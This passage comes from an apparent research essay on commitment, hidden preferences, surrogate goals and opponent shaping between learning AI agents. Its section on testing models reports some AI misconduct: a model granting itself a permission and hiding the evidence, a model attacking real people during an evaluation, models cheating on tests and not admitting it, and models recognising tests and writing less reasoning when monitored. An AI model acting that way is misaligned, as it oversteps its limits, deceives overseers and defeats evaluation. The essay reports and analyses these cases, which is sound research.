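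Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with about one twenty-eighth as much training text by instead using conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This model also did better on a broader set of automated audits, where training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, though they do not fully understand why.

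In *Teaching Claude Why*, the reasons supported the behaviour in each case. A surrogate goal is harder to explain this way, because burning money does not hurt the user, so the obvious reasoning favours refusing to give in to a threat to burn it. The model would have to accept that an agent with a known policy of giving in to these threats attracts less harmful threats, and then follow that policy even when giving in loses its user the market. Gauthier's critics raised the same conflict between judging acts and judging dispositions.

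A model can also infer different values from the same sample answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A model that learns to give in to threats to burn money might become averse to burning money, or more timid in general.

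More recently, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A surrogate goal needs an unusual mixture of breadth and narrowness, because it should cover every threat of the relevant kind, however the threatener phrases it, without affecting any other decision about money.

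The three-step method does not rely on the model's values generalising, but its detection step must recognise new cases. Oesterheld and colleagues defined a surrogate threat as a threat to burn the threatener's own banknotes. If an AI agent working for Alice threatened to destroy $100 of digital currency instead, a detector using this definition would miss the threat. The threat would then go untranslated, and Bob's agent would probably ignore it.

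## Whether others can see the modified payoffs

A surrogate goal changes Alice's threats only if she believes Bob's agent has it. The same is true of Column's bonus for Left. Row goes Down because it expects Left, and a bonus Row doesn't know about does not change what Row expects.

### When Row cannot tell which Column it faces

Suppose Row plays one game with each of many Columns. A share b of them have the bonus and play Left, and the rest play Right. Row knows b but cannot tell which kind of Column it is facing. It expects 6(1 − b) from Up and 5b + 4(1 − b) = 4 + b from Down, so it plays Down if b is above 2/7, or about 29%.

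| Share of Columns with the bonus | Row's move | True payoff with the bonus | True payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Up | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2/7 | Down | 5 | 6 |

The bonus lowers a Column's true payoff by 1 whatever Row does. Columns as a group do much better when the bonus is common, but a single Column has almost no effect on how common it is. If the more successful Columns spread, the bonus becomes rarer until fewer than 2/7 of Columns have it. Row then switches to Up, and the bonus keeps disappearing because it still lowers a Column's true payoff by 1.

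The same thing happens at the fishing lake, where a person slightly keener to fish gained only because the other person cut back. If the other person cannot see the change in preferences, they keep fishing as before, and the keener person loses a little.

### Which preferences are stable

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares visible and hidden preferences in general. It uses the indirect evolutionary approach, with individuals paired at random to play a two-person game. Players may see each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between.

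When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. For example, suppose everyone defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. If a few newcomers cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, they get 4 against the others, as everyone does, and 5 against each other, so mutual defection is not stable.

This seems to conflict with Heifetz and colleagues' result that visible distortions can leave a whole population worse off. The difference comes from which newcomers can appear. At the lake, two people would do best with efforts of about 3.33, which give each of them 16.67, while biased fishers get about 15.51. A visible type could upset a population of biased fishers if it put in the best effort with its own kind and behaved like the biased fishers when paired with them. The family of distortions in Heifetz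 and colleagues' example doesn't include such a type.

Dekel and colleagues find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with true payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching alone, is stable. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, and so is Up/Right in the running example, where switching would reduce Row's payoff from 6 to 4 and Column's from 1 to 0.

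Hidden preferences can still spread if their holders meet each other unusually often. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, rare individuals who always cooperate do better than defectors if more than 80% of their games are with each other, because they then average more than 4. But they gain because of whom they meet, and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the hidden preferences.

For outcomes in which everyone plays a definite action, Dekel and colleagues show that both conclusions mostly survive small changes in visibility. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing the other player's preferences. In a simplified example based on the earlier coordination game, matching on *a* gives each player 2, matching on *b* gives each player 1, and everyone starts out playing *b*. Newcomers also play *b*, except on the rare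 occasions when two of them recognise each other and both know it, and then they play *a*. The newcomers never get less than anyone else and occasionally get more.

A signal can be weak because it seldom arrives or because it tells the receiver little. Dekel and colleagues' surprising result concerns the first kind, a signal that may be very rare but fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proves that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable again, however often players receive it.

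The running example shows a similar contrast. Suppose nearly all Columns lack the bonus, and Row sees a Column's payoffs exactly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. A new Column with the bonus gets 5 when Row sees it and 0 when Row does not, so it averages 5p, which is more than 1 if p is above 1/5. Suppose instead that Row always gets a signal, but the signal is right only 80% of the time. If one Column in 100 has the bonus, a signal of "bonus" is correct only about 4% of the time, so Row ignores it and plays Up. Row acts on such signals only once about 9% of Columns have the bonus. With 99% accuracy, about 0.4% of Columns must still have it.

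### A commitment seen through noise

Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) raised a related problem for games in which only one player commits, and does so first. Suppose Column locks in Left or Right, and Row then receives a report of that choice, which is correct 99% of the time. One might expect Column to lock in Left and get almost 5.

But if Row is certain that Column has chosen Left, it will treat any report of Right as a mistake and go Down anyway. Row's move then does not depend on the report, so Column can choose Right and get 6. Column therefore does not choose Left for certain in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium in definite choices is Up/Right, the same as without commitment. Bagwell proved that even slight noise has this effect in a broad class of games.

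Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the advantage largely returns if players can randomise. In the running example, Column can choose Right just often enough that Row has to take a report of Right seriously. Row always goes Down after a report of Left, and after a report of Right goes Down just often enough to leave Column indifferent between Left and Right.

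| Accuracy of the report | Column chooses Left | Row goes Down after a report of Right | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48% | 50% | 4.25 |
| 80% | 62% | 67% | 4.67 |
| 90% | 78% | 75% | 4.88 |
| 99% | 98% | 80% | 4.99 |

As the noise shrinks, Column's payoff approaches the 5 it would get from a fully visible commitment to Left. If the report is right less than 60% of the time, no such equilibrium exists, and Column gets 1. The table's second column can also stand for the share of Columns in a population that have the bonus. At that share, Columns with and without the bonus earn the same, so neither kind spreads.

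Up/Right remains an equilibrium however accurate the reports are. If Row ignores them and plays Up, Column has no reason to choose Left, so Row has no reason to start paying attention. A commitment can therefore fail even when it is visible, because nobody expects anyone to make one.

### Showing preferences through early play

Wolpert and colleagues extend the persona model to noisy signals, where each player knows its own persona and receives imperfect information about the others'. They show that an equilibrium always exists but leave examples to later work. When the signals carry no information, they find that a player who can keep its true payoffs has no incentive to adopt different ones.

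A persona can still be useful without a signal if the player has to keep it for several games, because the player's early behaviour then shows others what to expect. Wolpert and colleagues call such personas "sticky" and give stubborn or traditional behaviour as examples.

They illustrate this with a game that differs from the running example only in that Row gets 0 instead of 4 at Down/Right. Column can be rational or "anti-rational". An anti-rational Column prefers lower payoffs to higher ones, so it plays Left. The players play the game twice, and Row sees the first result before the second round. In one equilibrium, Column is anti-rational, and Row plays Down in the first round and again in the second if Column played Left.

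| Column's persona | First round | Second round | Column's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-rational | Down/Left, 5 | Down/Left, 5 | 10 |
| Rational | Down/Right, 6 | Up/Right, 1 | 7 |

In other equilibria, Row plays Up in both rounds and Column does best to be rational. Wolpert and colleagues point out that these equilibria depend on an empty threat by Row. If Column played Left in the first round, Row would know that Column was anti-rational and would do better to play Down in the second.

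The table leaves out a third possibility, a selfish Column that plans ahead. It could play Left in the first round and Right in the second, for a total of 11. Wolpert and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each persona cares only about the current round, so a rational Column reveals itself in the first round. Without that assumption, Row learns little from seeing Left in the first round. Adding rounds would not help, because a selfish Column could imitate a committed one until the last round.

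Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model this kind of pretence. Individuals in their population differ in preferences and sophistication. Sophistication carries a fitness penalty, but in some encounters it lets an individual deceive a less sophisticated one about its preferences and intentions. In the other encounters, each sees the other's true preferences. Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, and that an efficient outcome is stable if the fitness penalty for being able to deceive is large enough compared with the gain from cheating.

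In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 6 instead of 5. If an impostor could fool its partners in half of its games, and in the other half they cooperated only if it did, deception would gain it an average of 0.5 per game. So visible preferences need not be impossible to fake, as long as the effort of faking them loses the impostor more than deception gains it.

### Inferring payoffs from play

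Kolumbus and Nisan's agents do not need to see each other's payoffs, because they respond to behaviour over many rounds. Showing modified payoffs through behaviour can lower an agent's payoff at first. Suppose Row uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1, and Column switches to Left after 100 rounds at Up/Right. Row is still more likely to play Up than Down for the next 33 rounds, and for most of that time Column gets less than its previous payoff of 1. Column makes up the loss after about 42 rounds, and from then on it gains almost 4 per round. If Column expected only 30 more rounds, it would do better to stay with Right.

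Watching Column play also leaves Row unsure how strongly Column prefers Left. A Column that always plays Left may value it at 1 more than Right or at 100 more. The difference matters if someone later offers Column an extra payoff of 2 to play Right.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outsider can measure such preferences. The outsider, called the "principal", starts out knowing nothing about the agents' utilities. It watches the regret-minimising agents play a game, and in each round it can pay them for particular actions and send them signals.

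Zhang and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to simply raise the payment for Right until Column's agent switches. A learning agent responds to its whole history, so it may keep playing Left long after Right has become more profitable. Also, if an agent has done much better than any single action would have done, it can play almost anything for a while and still count as a regret-minimiser.

Their method instead treats the payments as moves in a zero-sum game. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus the payments, and the principal tries to minimise that total. When the agent favours an action, the principal moves payments from that action to the others. On average, the payments approach a point where all actions are worth the same to the agent, so differences in the payments offset differences in its utilities. If Row always goes Down and Column's agent has the bonus of 2 for Left,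 the principal ends up paying 1 more for Right than for Left. If the agent has its owner's true payoffs, the principal ends up paying 1 more for Left.

When there are several agents, the principal uses signals to study them one at a time. The number of rounds it needs grows as a power of the number of possible outcomes, and halving the permitted error requires about four times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues also show that the total payment must grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

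The principal learns only how an agent compares its own actions, so it could not distinguish a bonus of 2 for Left from a penalty of 2 for Right. Both have the same effect on Column's behaviour, however. The method finds the payoffs that the agent learns from, which may differ from its owner's. That suits Row, who needs to know what the agent will do.

The guarantee requires an agent that is still learning from the payments. If Column's owner has stopped training the policy, it may play Left whatever the principal offers, and there are no current utilities to find. The result also requires payments. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a principal who can only vary its own moves cannot, in general, work out a learner's utilities unless it knows the details of the learning method.

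### Reading the program

Column could also disclose the program that will play for it. In Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium", each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, explain how this solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither player gains by switching.

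This program is fragile because it would defect against a copy with one extra blank line. Oesterheld's "robust" version runs the other program to find out what it would do and then does the same. Two such programs could keep running each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running the other, which eventually ends the chain.

Source code does not reveal everything players may need to know about each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton study private information, using the example of two countries that dispute a territory. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win a war with probability 70% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 or 0.2, respectively. Country 1 makes an offer and believes Country 2 is strong with probability 20%.

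Country 1 could always avoid war by offering 0.6, but it would keep only 0.4. Offering 0.2 gives it an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, even though only a weak Country 2 accepts. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

A strong Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find its weak point. If an attack there would lower its payoff by 0.3, then accepting an offer of 0.6 and being attacked would leave it with only 0.3. It does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

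In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, conditional disclosure, Country 2 submits a program that reveals its information only if Country 1's program commits to making a fair offer and not exploiting the weak point. If Country 2 is strong and the agreed offer is 0.7, Country 1 gets 0.3 and Country 2 gets 0.7, instead of the 0.2 and 0.6 they would expect from war. A weak country cannot claim the same offer, because players in the model can withhold information but not fake it.

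DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure while the others tried to punish it. The programs must not reveal private information to a player who deviates, since the punishment may depend on that player not knowing it. Earlier work without disclosure also required that no player gain by misstating its private information, a condition that can make an efficient result impossible. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the theorem as an upper limit on cooperation between very transparent agents, and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires.

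If Column's program looks up its payoffs in a table, Row can read the table and find the bonus. A trained neural network is harder to read. Column's owner can publish all the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but no single weight contains the value of Left. Row would also need to know that the published network is the one that will play.

Researchers can use a model's internal activity to learn some of what it is doing at a given moment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the evidence and presented this as harmless tidying. A tool that translates internal activity into words labelled it a clean-up to avoid detection. But Row needs to know what Column's model would do after Down, and Row has to choose before that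 situation arises.

### Testing a trained model

Row can try to test Column's response to Down in advance. Unlike a person, a model can face the same choice thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials. If Row had a copy of Column's model, Row could tell the copy that Row had gone Down and see whether the copy played Left.

Testing the model works well if it treats the test like the real game. Suppose Row initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is committed to Left. An uncommitted model plays Left when it recognises a test and Right otherwise. Row goes Down only if it thinks the probability of Left is above 2/7.

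| Chance that an uncommitted model recognises each test | Tests with Left needed to persuade Row |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 13 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

These figures assume that the model's chance of recognising one test doesn't depend on whether it recognises the others. In practice, the model may recognise every test Row runs from the same clue, in which case repeating the tests adds little.

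Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. AISI has warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

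A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses a measure that comes closer to showing whether the model acts on it. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

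OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about what a test is looking for. Surprisingly, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But Row needs to know whether one particular model will play Left at least 2/7 of the time, and Row can't learn that from a ranking.

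Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its assigned task during an AISI test in July 2026. Newer models behaved better in similar situations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. Column's owner would face the same doubt if it offered perfect test results as proof of a commitment.

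Bad test results are more informative than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same standard, playing Right in a test counts against a model's claim to be committed, whatever the model thought was happening, but playing Left does not prove the claim.

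Row could ask the model what it would do, but models' accounts of their own behaviour can be unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models, with 475 runs each, and that all five cheated at least once. When the testers asked about it, the models identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

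A model that suspects that every game is a test could still be a reliable partner, because it would treat the real game as a possible test too. Tests lose their value when the model can tell them apart from the real game. The 96% figure comes only from tests, so it does not show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell the difference.

Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates the difference. In the earlier version with a simulated city, paying gains the agent 90 in the simulation and costs it 10 in the real city. A selfish agent that expects to pay therefore has reason to pay whenever it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above 10%. Once it can be more than 90% sure that the city is real, it does better to keep the money, even if it paid in every simulation the driver ran.

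## What happens to a commitment while everyone keeps learning

Even if Row can read Column's policy perfectly and sees that it plays Left, Row still needs the policy to stay the same. A contract can guarantee this, and so can a rule that lets owners set their agents' payoffs only once. Without such a guarantee, Column's owner may retrain Column, or Column may keep learning.

### When reverting pays

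Suppose Row and Column play many rounds, and Column has been getting 5 a round by playing Left. If Column switches back to Right, it gets 6 a round for the n rounds that Row takes to relearn, and 1 a round after that. Compared with staying on Left, Column gains 1 in each of the first n rounds and loses 4 in every later one.

If Column discounts each round of delay by a factor d, the first n rounds carry a share 1 − dⁿ of the total weight. Reverting therefore pays when

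1 − dⁿ > 4dⁿ, or dⁿ < 1/5

| Discount factor | Reverting pays if Row takes at least |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 rounds |
| 0.99 | 161 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,609 rounds |

A commitment is therefore weaker when the follower relearns slowly. If Row relearns within 10 rounds, even a Column with a discount factor of 0.9 does better by staying on Left. But if both know when the game will end, Column does best by switching n rounds before the end, because Row has no time to relearn.

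An agent that learns from single acts never makes this calculation. If it learns from its true payoffs, it drifts towards Right no matter how quickly Row responds. The calculation matters to an owner deciding whether to retrain Column, and to a learner that accounts for Row's reactions.

### Followers with long memories

Many learning methods respond to the whole history of play. Suppose Row always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far. Each round of Left adds 5 to Down's lead, and each round of Right subtracts 2. After 100 rounds of Left, Row will keep playing Down for 250 rounds of Right. The longer Column keeps its commitment, the more it can gain by breaking it. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking it becomes worthwhile after 65 rounds of Left.

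Over those 350 rounds, Column averages about 5.71 and Row about 4.29, the same as under Column's best mixed commitment, because Column has played Right in five-sevenths of the rounds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that Column can't do better than this in the long run against a regret-minimising learner with only two actions. They also prove that a leader can secure almost its full Stackelberg value against any regret-minimising learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. The leader plays its best mixture, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the intended reply. The share of rounds in which the learner chooses another reply then shrinks towards zero.

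When the learner has three actions, a leader can sometimes get more by changing its behaviour midway. Deng and colleagues give a game like this one, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed mixture gives the leader more than 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner answers with Middle, and otherwise Bottom is too rare for the leader to profit from Right. The leader does better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner first settles on Left, whose total payoff reaches 5. Once the leader switches, Left loses this small advantage within a few rounds. Middle is 500 behind and takes the rest of the game to catch up, so the learner plays Right and the leader gets 2 a round. The leader averages almost 1 a round over the whole game.

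A learner can protect itself by meeting a stronger standard called no swap regret. For each action, this standard tests whether a different one would have done better in the rounds where the learner chose that action. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot get more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner.

The leader's guarantee weakens when it faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value. The learners may settle into a joint pattern of play that is not a Nash equilibrium, and the leader can count only on a lower benchmark that allows for such patterns.

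### Which learner leads

If one player updates its policy much more often than the other, the fast player can get close to a best response between the slow player's updates. The slow player then sees how each of its policies does once the other has responded, which is what it needs to learn the value of a commitment. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) illustrates this with spam filters. A filter that stays in place for months leads, because spammers adapt to it, but if its operator retrains it every few hours while spammers change their emails weekly, the spammers lead.

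Zrnic and colleagues also analyse a model that predicts an outcome from a person's data. In a simple case, the feature's true weight is 1, and people can inflate the feature by any amount m up to 2 to get a higher prediction. If people inflate it by m, the model's best weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), so inflation raises their predictions by m/(1 + m²).

| Who updates slowly and leads | Inflation | Weight on the feature | People's gain | Added prediction loss |
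|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's operator | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| The people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when people lead and the model adjusts to them. People then gain by limiting how much they inflate the feature, because the model gives it more weight as a result. When the model is fixed, they gain by inflating the feature as much as they can.

Zrnic and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the fast side gets close enough to its best response between slow updates. The slow side must also learn well from the delayed results, which is easier if its payoff changes smoothly with its policy. They also simulated a related model, with 50,000 slow updates and 200 fast updates after each. Both sides again did better with the people leading when people could inflate their features substantially and either few or half of the cases were truly positive.

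Separating the speeds does not guarantee the best commitment. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the two learners different learning rates and proves convergence only to a first-order stationary point, where small changes bring no immediate improvement. Such a point can be far from the best outcome. In the running example, a slow Column that starts at Right does worse if it plays Left slightly more often, because Row stays at Up until the probability of Left exceeds 2/7. To gain, Column would need to take a large step or start out playing Left often enough.

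In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) simulated a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each player gets 1 at its preferred outcome, 0.1 at the other's, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. One player used multiplicative weights, and the other used a no-swap-regret method that learned about half as fast. The no-swap-regret player averaged 0.36 and the multiplicative-weights player averaged 0.70. When they equalised the learning rates, the averages were 0.55 and 0.53.

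Both learners began by choosing at random. The faster one settled on its favourite action first, and the slower one then adapted to it. A slow learner leads only if it already has a definite policy for the other player to respond to.

### Training a leader against its followers

A developer can also build the two speeds into a training procedure. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, state two conditions under which the leader's best policy in training gives a Stackelberg outcome:

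- For every policy the leader tries, the follower must reach its best response.
- The leader's score must come only from play against that best response.

The second condition excludes rewards from the period when the follower is still learning. In the running example, those rewards include the 6 a round that Column gets from Right before Row relearns. If they were counted and Row took long enough to relearn, training would favour Right.

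Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that standard reinforcement learning can fail against a follower that best-responds at once, even though such a follower might seem ideal. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader benefits from threatening to retaliate against defection. If the follower sees the threat in the leader's policy and always cooperates, the leader never has to retaliate, so training never reinforces retaliation, even though the leader's success depends on it.

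Their solution is to start each training episode with questions. The leader first has to show how it would act at the start of the game, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. It gets no reward for these answers, but the follower uses them to choose its best response. The leader then plays the real game and earns its reward. Because its answers are now actions that affect this later reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can give them credit.

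Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained a follower to respond well to many random leaders, then trained a leader against it. On 12 repeated games with two actions, the method reached or came very close to the best possible result after about 50,000 steps. An earlier method used 1.28 billion steps to get similar results.

Another experiment used a version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which one player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other. The buyer scores 1 for each alien it shoots, and the seller scores only 0.1, so both can gain from trade. When the seller led, it learned to charge nearly as much as a bullet was worth to the buyer. When the buyer led, it learned to refuse all but low prices. The leader took almost all the gains from trade in both cases.

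This training works only if the leader acts in the real game as it did when answering the questions. Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that giving the leader a step counter could be enough to make learning fail, because the leader could then distinguish the questions from the real game. Row has the same problem when it tests a model that detects when it is being tested.

### Shaping another agent's learning

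An agent can also account for another agent's learning directly. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential method for this in 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). It adjusts the agent's policy according to the payoff the agent will get after the other player's next update.

Let x be the probability that Column plays Left and y the probability that Row plays Down. Column's expected payoff is

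1 − x + 5y

An ordinary learner holds y fixed. It finds that the payoff falls as x rises, with a slope of −1, so it moves towards Right. But Row is learning too. The slope of Row's own payoff with respect to y is 7x − 2, so if Row learns at rate η, its next update changes y by η(7x − 2). After that update, Column's payoff will be

1 − x + 5y + 5η(7x − 2)

The slope with respect to x is now 35η − 1, so a LOLA learner moves towards Left if η is above 1/35, or about 0.029. If Row learns more slowly than that, one update doesn't make up for Column's loss, and Column still moves towards Right. With η at 0.01, however, the slope becomes positive if Column looks ahead to its payoff after three of Row's updates.

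Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe how two LOLA agents trained together learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperating as long as the other did. They also describe LOLA's limits: it requires knowledge of the other agent's learning rule, depends on quantities that are hard to estimate accurately, and accounts for only the immediate effect on the other's learning.

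Later methods avoid these problems by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. Garcia Segura and colleagues applied this approach to two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its policy after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The other, the "shaper", received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after 100 rounds, to increase its total reward over all of them.

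| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners mostly ended up hunting hares, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper defected nearly all the time and got its opponent to keep cooperating.

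The opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have got at least 1 by defecting, so the shaper was profiting from the opponent's incomplete learning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes distinguish shaping, which exploits the way others learn, from Stackelberg leadership, which seeks a policy that still works after others have adapted fully. Left is such a policy for Column, because Row can do no better than Down against it.

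Garcia Segura and colleagues also modified a shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Both agents learned to cooperate, and the opponent got 2.86. The shaper's recorded reward of 5.88 includes the modification, and its true payoff was presumably close to its opponent's. The modified payoffs therefore helped the pair, but a shaper with unmodified payoffs got more. In another variant, the shaper's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which changed the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects.

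Two agents that can shape each other may end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Prisoner's Dilemma games of 100 rounds. The agents played half of their games against randomly chosen fixed strategies and half against each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to work out their opponent's strategy and adapt to it during a game, while their weights stayed fixed. Training changed the weights more slowly, from one batch of games to the next.

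Weis and colleagues took the process apart in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the payoffs.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through the updates to their weights.

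The agents cooperated only when they had to work out whom they faced. If they learned their opponents' identities at the start, or never met the fixed strategies, they ended up defecting. The experiments cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas Row and Column disagree about which of their two main outcomes is better.

### Refusing to adapt

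A follower that adapts gives others a reason to influence what it learns, so it may do better by refusing to adapt. Suppose Column plays Left because it has learned that Row responds with Down. If Row keeps playing Up instead, Column gets 0 from Left and would get 1 from Right. If Column is still learning, it may return to Right, which gives Row 6 instead of 5.

Both players lose something while neither gives way. The next table shows how long each could hold out and still benefit overall if the other then gave way for good, with a discount factor of 0.99.

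| | Loss per round while holding out | Gain per round afterwards | Longest stand that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, playing Up | 5 | 1 | 18 rounds |
| Column, playing Left | 1 | 4 | 160 rounds |

Column has more to gain and less to lose than Row, so it can outlast Row if it looks far enough ahead. But a learner may give up long before then. If Column judges Left by its first 20 rounds, all of which bring 0, it will abandon a commitment that would have left it better off. Row would still lose slightly more than it gained, because it can hold out for at most 18 rounds and come out ahead. If Column gave up after 10 rounds, Row would gain overall.

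In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment with Chicken, training produced this kind of stubbornness. Each player wants to go straight while the other swerves. Early in training, the shaper began swerving much less often, and its opponent learned to swerve. Unlike the exploited opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this one had no better reply. The experiment paired the shaper with an ordinary learner and did not test two shapers that both refuse to swerve.

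### Races to commit first

If Row commits to Up and Column commits to Left, both get 0. The choice of whether to commit is therefore itself a game. In the table below, Row's payoff comes first, and a player that stays free sees the other's commitment and responds to it.

| | Column commits to Left | Column stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **Row commits to Up** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row stays free** | 5, 5 | 6, 1 |

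Each player does better to stay free once the other has committed. Column wants to commit as long as it thinks there is less than an 80% chance that Row already has. Row gains from committing only if Column finds out in time to be deterred. Each therefore has a reason to commit early and visibly, perhaps before it has learned much about the other. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 as the problem of "commitment races".

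One remedy is to let a coin toss decide who commits, as in Airiau and Sen's rules. Nobody then gets 0, but without that risk Row does better by contesting Column's commitment than by accepting it. Both players also have to agree to the toss, and a player that expects to win the race has little reason to agree.

Column could instead make its commitment conditional, playing Left unless Row has already committed to Up. This avoids the clash but rewards Row for committing first. If Column has a policy of ignoring Row's earlier commitments, Row has no reason to commit first. But if Row does so anyway, by mistake or because it doesn't know about the policy, both get 0.

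The players could also agree in advance on what happens after a clash, using renegotiation programs like those of DiGiovanni and colleagues. In this game, the programs might replace half of all clashes with Up/Right, so that a clash would be worth 3 to Row and 0.5 to Column on average. Row would still rather accept Column's commitment and get 5, and Column would still rather accept Row's and get 1. But because a clash would be less bad, Column would commit if it thought the probability that Row had committed was below 89%, instead of 80%. This could lead to more clashes, which would offset some of the benefit.

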